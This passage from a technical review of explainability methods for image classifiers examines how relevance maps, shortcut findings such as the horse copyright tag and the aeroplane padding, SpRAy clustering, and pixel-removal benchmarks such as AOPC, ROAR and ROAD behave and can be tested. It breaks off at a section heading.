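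This is sensible advice on how to read maps, because a blurred map makes it easier to see which part of a scene holds most of the relevance. It is weaker as a claim that coarse and fine maps show two kinds of information. Suppose a filter position with relevance 121 has detected a thin vertical line. A fine map might put 11 on each of the line's 11 pixels, while the coarse map puts 1 on each of the 121 pixels in the patch. Both start from the same relevance in the first layer, but the coarse map discards where in the patch it belongs. The "focus of attention" is then the same explanation at a lower resolution. The paper also reports no measurements beyond the classifiers' accuracy, so it does not test whether covering the supposed focus would lower the score.

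The example shows that a low cut-off is fairly harmless. Relevance stays within the patch its filter covers, so spreading it evenly in the first layer can move it by at most 10 pixels along each axis in CaffeNet and 6 in GoogLeNet.

### Matching the granularity of different networks

In the face study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used even spreading in "some of the lower layers" but did not list which. Each entry in the table gives the two values they had to match, the width of a neuron's receptive field and the distance to its neighbour's field, both in pixels.

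| Layer where even spreading begins | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 11, spacing 4 | 7, spacing 2 | 3, spacing 1 |
| First pooling layer | 19, spacing 8 | 11, spacing 4 | 6, spacing 2 |
| Second pooling layer | 67, spacing 16 | 27, spacing 8 | 16, spacing 4 |

CaffeNet's first convolution and GoogLeNet's first pooling layer have the same spacing and the same receptive field, 11 pixels wide. VGG-16 has no layer that matches both. Its second pooling layer has the same spacing, but its receptive field is 16 pixels wide. Using it as the cut-off also discards the learned weights of four convolutional layers, compared with one in each of the other two networks.

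Two networks can spread relevance over the same width and still produce visibly different patterns. When CaffeNet's first layer spreads relevance evenly, each filter position produces a flat square with hard edges, 11 pixels wide. GoogLeNet reaches the same width in two steps. A pooling neuron first divides its relevance among three filter positions per axis, and each position then spreads its share over 7 pixels. Because the three patches overlap, the 11 pixels receive shares in the ratio 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, which produces a spot that fades towards its edges. This difference may be why spreading relevance evenly worked only partly in the face study.

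Small strides make a relevance map both "fine" and "smooth," although the words sound like opposites. The map can change in smaller steps, which makes its blocks harder to see.

### Maps drawn at a late layer

Some methods produce coarse maps by design. Class activation mapping suits GoogLeNet particularly well, because the network averages each channel of its last 7×7 grid and then computes the class score with a single linear layer. Let Aₖ(x, y) be the activation of channel k in one cell of the grid, and wₖ the channel's weight for the chosen class. Leaving out the bias, the score is

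f = Σₖ wₖ · (1/49) Σₓ,ᵧ Aₖ(x, y) = (1/49) Σₓ,ᵧ M(x, y), with M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(x, y)

The 49 values of M form the map, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. Their average equals the score. LRP gives the same map, up to a factor of 1/49, if the user applies the basic rule to the last two steps, stops there and sums over the channels.

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping to networks with other final layers. It replaces wₖ with the slope of the score with respect to channel k, averaged over all cells, and sets negative values in the finished map to zero. In GoogLeNet the slope is wₖ/49 in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, scaled down and without its negative part. In CaffeNet the fully connected layers can make the slope differ between cells. If a channel has slope 2 in the upper half of the grid and −2 in the lower half, its average slope is zero and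 the channel disappears from the map, even though it may strongly affect the score. Grad-CAM's values also need not add up to the score in CaffeNet.

Drawing maps at the last convolutional layer also reverses the order of the two networks, giving the older one, CaffeNet, the finer map by cell spacing. Two pooling layers shrink CaffeNet's 55×55 grid to 27×27 and then 13×13, so its cells are about 16 pixels apart, while those in GoogLeNet's 7×7 grid are 32 pixels apart. A user who wants more detail from GoogLeNet can use the 14×14 grid that Szegedy and colleagues list before the last max-pooling layer, but the simple formula above no longer applies.

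Such a map is blocky, but its main problem is that enlarging it places each cell's value on the part of the image beneath that cell, when the neuron may have responded to another part. Along the widest path through GoogLeNet, the receptive field is already 235 pixels wide at the fourth of the nine Inception modules, wider than the 224-pixel image. The centre of the field usually counts most because more paths lead from there, as in the sequence of shares above, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Spreading relevance evenly at the first layer can misplace it by a few pixels, whereas a map drawn at the last layer could in principle put it on the wrong side of the picture.

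### When coarseness exposed a defect

A coarse pattern in a visualisation has led to a better network at least once. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined AlexNet with a method that projects a single neuron's activation back to the pixels. The method sets every other activation in that layer to zero and works downwards. At each pooling layer, it puts the value back where the maximum had been. It then applies a ReLU and runs the filters in reverse. The resulting picture shows the structure that excited the neuron, but does not divide up a class score.

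Zeiler and Fergus found two problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters responded to very fine or very broad patterns, with little in between. The pictures for the second layer also contained aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a filter with a stride of 4, applied at columns 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, meets them at points 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their cycle, so its outputs repeat only after 20 pixels. The next layer cannot distinguish these stripes from stripes four times as wide using this filter's outputs alone. At a stride of 2, the samples are close enough to capture the true period.

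Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2, the same values that GoogLeNet later used. The second-layer pictures became cleaner, and the error on the ImageNet validation images fell:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as replicated by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their modified network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Modified network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
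| Five original AlexNets, averaged | 38.1% | 16.4% |

The gain was large enough that one modified network did almost as well as the averaged predictions of five AlexNets. But it does not measure the harm done by aliasing, because the filter size changed along with the stride. The modified network also had a stride of 2 in its second convolutional layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's were split between two graphics cards. An experiment on aliasing alone would have changed only the stride, or only smoothed the filter outputs before sampling them.

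With the extra stride, the modified network's grid shrinks from 110 positions per axis to 55, 26 and 13, according to the diagram in the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. AlexNet's grid goes from 55 to 27 and then 13. Both networks therefore sample the image equally coarsely by the end of the second stage, but the modified one gets there in smaller steps. The defect in AlexNet was therefore that it did too much of the coarse sampling at once, before it had extracted enough from the pixels, rather than the coarse sampling itself.

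This case suggests why GoogLeNet has both finer maps and higher accuracy. A smaller first-layer stride makes the map finer and may also improve accuracy by preserving information. If the change improved CaffeNet's accuracy by the same 1.6 points, it would account for about a fifth of the gap between CaffeNet's 19.6% error and the roughly 11% of a single GoogLeNet, though this estimate is rough because many things changed at once. GoogLeNet's map could therefore be finer than CaffeNet's without being any more faithful.

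Later work found related defects in newer networks. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, averaged the activations in each layer and looked for lines, grids and checkerboards. They also fed the networks random noise or a single colour to separate these patterns from the content of a photograph. The same control would be useful for relevance maps, since a grid in the map of a blank picture cannot come from any object.

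They also trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on images 224 and 225 pixels wide. Such networks add a border of zeros around each grid before filtering. With 224 pixels, the layers with stride 2 never reached the zeros on the right and bottom, and the average filter in several of those layers became lopsided. With 225 pixels, the asymmetry disappeared. The sampling had thus changed what the network learned, which makes it harder to separate the features of a map that come from the architecture from those that come from training.

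### From the texture of a map to the use of the image

A network can respond to small details even when its relevance map is blocky. CaffeNet's first layer multiplies each of the 121 pixels in a patch by its own weight, so a line one pixel wide can change the result. Spreading relevance evenly over the patch would hide that line in the map without changing the network. The basic rule can produce maps of deep networks that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, but much of that variation is noise from shattered gradients, so a fine map does not necessarily show that fine details matter.

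The granularity of a network's relevance maps is also a poor predictor of its accuracy. VGG-16, which samples the image at every pixel, beat GoogLeNet at predicting gender in the face study. But GoogLeNet had a lower top-5 error than VGG's entry in the 2014 ImageNet contest, 6.6% compared with 7.3%, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues.

Sparsity is harder to judge because it depends on the scale. When relevance is spread evenly, one active filter position marks 121 pixels in CaffeNet and 49 in GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's map of a small feature can therefore be more than twice as sparse, measured by the number of pixels that hold most of the relevance, even if both networks respond to the same thing. The effect nearly vanishes for large regions. If an animal's head is 80 pixels wide, a 10-pixel shift cannot move the relevance from its hindquarters to its face.

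First-layer filters and strides therefore do not explain why GoogLeNet's maps concentrate more on animal faces. The cause may still be the propagation rule or the higher layers, whose receptive fields are at least as wide as the face. Filters and strides could explain finer differences, which weakens claims such as that one network uses the edge of an eyelid and the other the whole eye. Blurring the photograph slightly and checking whether the score falls is a better test of whether a network needs such detail than examining the texture of its map.

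## Claims read off maps, tested by editing images

Researchers have edited images to test two claims drawn from relevance maps, one about a copyright tag on horse pictures and one about the borders of aeroplane pictures. Both results supported the maps. The claims about sheep outlines and animal faces were made without such a test, though later experiments on altered images bear on the claim about sheep outlines.

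### The copyright tag on horse pictures

The Fisher vector classifier and the CaffeNet-based network recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. In one horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, that map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed.

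Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the case further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.) The researchers found similar tags on about a fifth of the VOC horse pictures, all from one online collection. After they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The classifier also detected no horse in a picture of a sports car in a green meadow until they pasted the tag onto it.

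The second edit matters because erasing the tag alone leaves other explanations open, such as the retouched corner disturbing the classifier. It is hard to see why clumsy retouching would make the classifier label a car as a horse. The meadow may have helped, since horses often stand on grass, but it was not enough without the tag.

The two papers describe the effect on the Fisher vector map differently. In the 2019 paper, the relevance on the tag disappears and the rest of the map stays the same. The map could still look completely different if the tag had held nearly all the relevance and the colours were scaled to each map's largest value.

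These edits cover only a few pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked more broadly by comparing results on horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence than an edit, because pictures from one collection may be alike in other ways.

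The same kind of comparison can also mislead. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures that contained a show-jumping hurdle, which suggests that both used it, but the network's maps had relevance on the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead. The team concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles. That is plausible, but it relies on the maps, and erasing the hurdles would test it directly.

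It is also unclear why the network did not rely on the tag. The 2015 paper credits the network's higher overall accuracy and its "deep multi-task properties", while the 2019 paper credits its earlier training on ImageNet. But the two classifiers were also trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition and the network on the 2012 edition. If tagged pictures were rarer in the later edition, the network had fewer chances to learn the shortcut.

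The 2019 paper also includes a small test of the boat claim. Bach and colleagues had predicted that the Fisher vector classifier, whose maps highlighted the water, would do badly on boats out of the water. For a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier's output counted strongly against "boat" and the predicted label was "aeroplane", while the network's map had positive relevance on the outline of the wreck. This fits the prediction, but a shipwreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than the missing water, so replacing the water under an ordinary boat would be a cleaner test.

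### Sorting thousands of maps

Nobody can inspect every map of a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a class's maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20×20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
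3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Estimate from these links how many separate groups there are, and assign each map to a group.
5. Look at examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is the strength of the link between maps i and j, or zero if there is none. D has the sum of each map's link strengths on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we give every map i a number xᵢ, then

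xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs of maps

This is zero only if linked maps have the same number. If no links join the groups, each group can have its own number, so L has one zero eigenvalue per group. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups, and SpRAy looks for such gaps. In practice the team used a normalised version of L, which makes it possible to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

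The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One had relevance on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two had it on the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures, presumably because the tag falls on different grid cells in each format. When the team clustered the photographs themselves, or the network's maps, the eigenvalues indicated only one group, so neither clustering separated out the tagged pictures.

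#### The border of the aeroplane pictures

SpRAy's more valuable finding was a flaw in the network that the team had missed when inspecting maps of all 20 classes by eye. In one small group of aeroplane maps, the relevance was on the top and bottom borders of the image.

The way the team had prepared the pictures caused this. The network takes square inputs, so they scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the square by repeating the border pixels, and cut out the central 227×227 pixels. In a 4:3 landscape picture, this leaves a strip of 17 or 18 repeated pixels at the top and bottom. In pictures of flying aeroplanes, these strips are usually plain blue.

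To test whether the network used the strips, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the content, cropping the picture, or filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, all five lowered the average "aeroplane" score, noise the most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

Noise is so unlike ordinary photographs that it might lower the score for many reasons. The results for pictures without aeroplanes are more convincing. In those pictures, sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The rise was larger for about 3,800 landscape pictures, where the strips are at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait pictures, where they are at the sides. This matches the maps, which showed little relevance at the side borders.

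The padding test is better evidence than the horse edits because it covers whole sets of pictures. It also qualifies the 2015 paper's conclusion that the network ignores context. Aeroplanes were among the classes with the network's lowest ratios of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it, but a class average can hide a cue that dominates only a small group of pictures.

#### Limits and later uses

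A group of similar maps does not always indicate a problem, so a person still has to judge what the maps have in common. SpRAy can also miss problems. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes it as limited to well-localised biases. An artefact that appears in a different place each time, or a tint over the whole picture, may not produce similar maps. A misleading cue present in every picture of a class may also go unnoticed, because there is no contrasting group.

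*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* adapts the method to larger datasets by using the eigenvalue gaps to rank classes, so users know which to inspect first. It also plots the maps in two dimensions, using coordinates from the clustering step. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. It notes that the original paper gives no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering to other methods, and suggests that its ability to find irregularly shaped groups may be one reason.

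*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans. The method reduces the scans and their LRP maps to a resolution of 2 mm, clusters them and averages the maps in each cluster. The paper attributes the shortcut to skull-stripping, a routine preparation step that removes everything but the brain from the scan. The shortcut involving aeroplane borders also came from preparing the images. *Ensuring medical AI safety* also describes comparing relevance in the hidden layers, summed over all positions, which might reveal cues that have no fixed place in the image.

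### Outlines, textures and small patches

The claim about sheep is harder to test than the one about the tag because researchers can't simply erase an outline. Bach and colleagues concluded from two photographs that the CaffeNet-based network recognises sheep by their exact shape and makes little use of wool. Later experiments with ImageNet-trained networks seemed to show the opposite.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four tested networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 images in 16 categories and left out the 80 whose shape and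 texture came from the same category. People and networks then classified the remaining images.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common for both people and networks. All four networks favoured texture. AlexNet, the least accurate of them on ImageNet, favoured it least, so better accuracy did not come with greater use of shape.

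The preference for texture over shape depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. A network trained on different data, such as the one adapted to PASCAL VOC, could therefore have a different preference from these four.

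#### A classifier that has no access to the whole shape

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without using overall shape. They modified ResNet-50 to limit the receptive field of its highest convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. These networks, called BagNets, compute evidence for each class from each small patch separately and average it over the image, so rearranging the patches would not change the result.

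With patches of 17×17 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33×33 pixels it reached 87.6%. Accuracy at AlexNet's level is therefore no evidence that a network recognises whole shapes, though AlexNet itself may work differently from a BagNet.

BagNet maps need no propagation rule, because each patch's contribution to the score is known exactly. On ten randomly chosen test pictures, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on distinctive details, such as animals' eyes and legs. Some cues were less sensible. For example, BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera.

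These maps considerably weaken the argument from the sheep maps. Relevance can follow an object's outline even if the classifier only combines small pieces and cannot tell whether they form a complete animal. A map shows where the evidence is, but a classifier that recognises the whole outline and one that recognises short curved edges could produce the same map.

Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures in a way that roughly preserves small visual patterns but destroys their layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. In a second test, they masked parts of a picture separately and together. For VGG-16, the effect of masking parts together was close to the sum of the effects of masking each alone when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper, more accurate networks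 showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

#### The challenge to the texture account

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which one prevails when they conflict, but not how much the network depends on either. They also criticise the images because the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage, and often included local shapes. For example, the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles.

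A control experiment in the 2018 paper partly supports the point about the background. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture weakened. They caution that these images separate shape from texture less clearly.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

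| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, as they acknowledge.

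The low score after the 6×6 shuffle is consistent with BagNets' ability to classify images from 33-pixel patches. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single tile, and the shuffle cuts through nearly all the local features a BagNet could use. The 3×3 shuffle leaves about 43% of the patches intact, and ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy under it.

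All three papers therefore suggest that standard ImageNet networks depend less on the overall arrangement of an object than people once assumed. They differ on whether to call the local cues texture or shape, which is partly a matter of definition. A patch of wool is texture and a hoof is a local shape, but a short stretch of woolly outline could count as either.

These results don't contradict the sheep maps, but they make Bach and colleagues' explanation less likely. A network that uses local edges could also produce relevance along the outline. The experiments also used different data, and neither team tested the VOC-trained network. Geirhos and colleagues had no sheep among their categories, and Burgert and colleagues did not report results for AlexNet or GoogLeNet. To test the original claim, one could smooth the wool in sheep photographs while keeping the outline, then alter the outline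 while keeping the wool, and measure the VOC-trained network's "sheep" score each time.

### Animal faces

The two papers that suggested GoogLeNet focuses more on animal faces than CaffeNet does supported this with maps, not with edited images. The texture experiments, which compare AlexNet with GoogLeNet, can't settle the question either, because a preference for texture could involve the fur on the face as much as the fur on the back. The BagNet maps show that eyes can provide a lot of evidence to a patch-based classifier, but they don't show how CaffeNet and GoogLeNet differ.

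Covering the face would be a more direct test, but the aeroplane experiment shows that the covering itself can affect the result. A plain sky-blue area was evidence for "aeroplane", so a plain grey square might also count for or against a class, and its effect might differ between the two networks. Researchers should repeat the test with several kinds of covering. They could also paste an animal's face onto another species' body and check which animal each network recognises.

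### What an edit adds to a map

The edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag and that the network used the aeroplane borders. In both cases, the map marked a region, and editing that region changed the score. An edit can also reveal an effect that a map misses, as removing x₂ did in the two-input network.

Maps are still useful because an edit requires some idea of what to change. People had used the VOC photographs as a benchmark for years without noticing, until they saw the maps, that the tags predicted which photographs showed horses. The best use of a relevance map may therefore be to find image features to test by editing.

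We can't tell from two successes how often such candidates turn out to be right. Both cues were easy to replace and either small or at the edge of the picture, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking shortcut than a suspicion that testing didn't confirm. To estimate the success rate, they would have to list every claim drawn from a set of maps before testing any, and then test them all.

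## Tests that remove the pixels a map ranks highest

Pixel-flipping, the usual name for pixel removal, tests a whole map, so nobody has to read a claim off the map first, as they do before testing it with an edit. A computer can run pixel-flipping on thousands of images, and researchers often use the results to argue that a new explanation method is better than older ones.

### Removing regions in order of relevance

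When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they flipped single pixels of images in which every pixel had one of two values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs by replacing small regions:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant region with values that carry no information about the image, and run the network again.
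3. Replace the next region as well, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
4. Continue for L regions and average the falls in the score.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, so x⁽⁰⁾ is the original, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger area indicates a better map.

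Suppose an image has a score of 10, and a map ranks three regions in the order A, B, C. Replacing them one after another lowers the score to 6, 3 and 2. The falls from the original score are 0, 4, 7 and 8, so the area is 19/4 = 4.75. A second map ranks the same regions C, B, A, and replacing them in that order lowers the score to 9, 6 and 2. The falls are 0, 1, 4 and 8, so the area is 13/4 = 3.25, although both tests end with the same damaged image.

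The test depends only on the order in which a relevance map ranks the regions, so it does not measure much of what the map contains. In the two-input network, every propagation rule gave x₁ more relevance than x₂. Removing x₁ and then x₂ takes the score from 5 to 2 to 0, so every rule gets the same area of 8/3, even though x₂ counts for the class under some rules and against it under others.

### LRP, sensitivity and deconvolution

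Samek and colleagues ran the test on two networks. They tested CaffeNet on 5,040 ImageNet photographs. They tested a scene classifier trained on the MIT Places collection on 5,040 photographs from that collection and 5,040 from another, SUN397. They replaced regions of 9×9 pixels with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution. After 100 regions, they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

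They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, the deconvolution method that Zeiler and Fergus used to inspect AlexNet, and a random order. For LRP they used the original paper's settings (α = 2 with β = 1, ε = 0.01 and ε = 100) without tuning them.

LRP had the largest area on all three sets of photographs, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and sensitivity analysis last. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suspect this happened because the network had not trained on such photographs, which makes its gradients unreliable there.

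The comparison is a little unfair to sensitivity analysis, because a gradient measures the effect of a slight change, while the test replaces 81 pixels with random colours. The result shows that gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly, but it doesn't test their accuracy for small ones.

The paper also cites smaller compressed files as an advantage of LRP. For the ImageNet photographs, the maps saved as PNG files averaged 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for sensitivity analysis. A smaller file doesn't show that a map is faithful, because blurring a noisy map would also shrink its file.

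Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) report the same kind of test for GoogLeNet in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, again with 9×9 patches and 5,040 ImageNet photographs. The score fell much faster when they removed patches in the order given by LRP than in the order given by sensitivity analysis. They did not test deconvolution.

### Damaged images and retraining

Blocks of random colour raise the same problem as the noise strips in the aeroplane pictures. The score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the blocks removed evidence the network needs.

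Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so over four fifths of the fall had come from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

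The 2015 test was less extreme, since it replaced at most 15.7% of each image. It also had a control that replaced the same amount in random order. This is a reasonable but partial defence, because replacing the same amount may disrupt a network more in some places than in others.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the replaced pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining ones. Hooker and colleagues tested this on three sets of photographs (ImageNet, birds and food), at five levels of removal from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks each time.

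The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals at each ReLU) did no better than a random choice of pixels or a filter that marks the edges in the photograph. Averaging each method's maps over 15 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) did not help, but squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave far better results than a random choice.

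Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so their results do not show that LRP is no better than chance. They also warn against treating the basic methods they chose as representative of other methods.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. If a classifier trained on the horse pictures relies on the copyright tag, a faithful map ranks the tag first. After the tag is removed from every picture, a new classifier can learn to recognise the horse with little loss of accuracy, and the faithful map then gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall while other pixels hold the same information. Their test is better at finding which pixels are informative in a dataset than at finding which ones a particular network uses.

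### Information in the shape of the holes

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the holes appear on that side. A retrained network can use the position of the holes to find the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the test rates the good map poorly.

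To measure this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they trained a network on only the masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels a method would remove. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. This may explain why Hooker and colleagues' basic methods could do worse than random, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

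Rong and colleagues make the missing pixels hard to see by filling each one with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. Their test, called ROAD for "remove and debias", uses this filling and does not retrain the network.

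They then ranked eight methods under different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Filled with mean colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
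| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the better filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so users can skip it and save about 99% of the computation. The eight methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and smoothed versions of the two, so this study did not test LRP either. It also did not end the disagreement, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that ROAD scores are still inconsistent across models, datasets and stages of training.

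### Forty ways to remove a region

LRP does appear in Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They combined five ways of filling a region, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 versions of the test, and ran them all on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. These four examples from the paper rank LRP, integrated gradients and the gradient-based sensitivity map (here called saliency):

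| Filling | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of other photographs | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Pieces of other photographs | Least relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Content made by a diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Content made by a diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

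Integrated gradients ranks first or last depending on choices that few readers of a benchmark would think about. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could exploit this by changing harmless-looking settings until their preferred method ranks first.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what happens when regions are removed at random. If the filling confuses the network, the score collapses in any order. Even a perfect map then can't make it fall much faster, but there is a lot of room for a good map to keep it high by removing the least relevant regions first. With a realistic filling, it is the other way round. They therefore subtract one result from the other:

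symmetric relevance gain = average score (least relevant first) − average score (most relevant first)

In the example with regions A, B and C, the average scores are 27/4 = 6.75 and 21/4 = 5.25, so the gain is 1.5. Blücher and colleagues use class probabilities, so their gain can be at most 1, and a random map gets 0. The 40 versions of the test now produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

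| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, better of two fillings shown | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worse filling | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one region at a time (PredDiff) | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

LRP performs best among the methods that assign relevance to single pixels. Shapley values do better but take much more computation. They also have a natural advantage because they are calculated by removing regions, as the test does.

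Rankings can agree across 40 versions of a test and still be wrong, because the versions can share a bias. But if the ranking depends on the filling, results from a single filling mean little, and the symmetric gain at least removes that dependence. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that the ranking is highly sensitive to the filling.

The gap between LRP at 0.35 and gradient times input at 0.05 seems to come from LRP's modified rules. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the same result as gradient times input. ResNet-50 is not such a network, but the basic rule alone might still do little better than chance in this test.

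### Coarse and fine maps in removal tests

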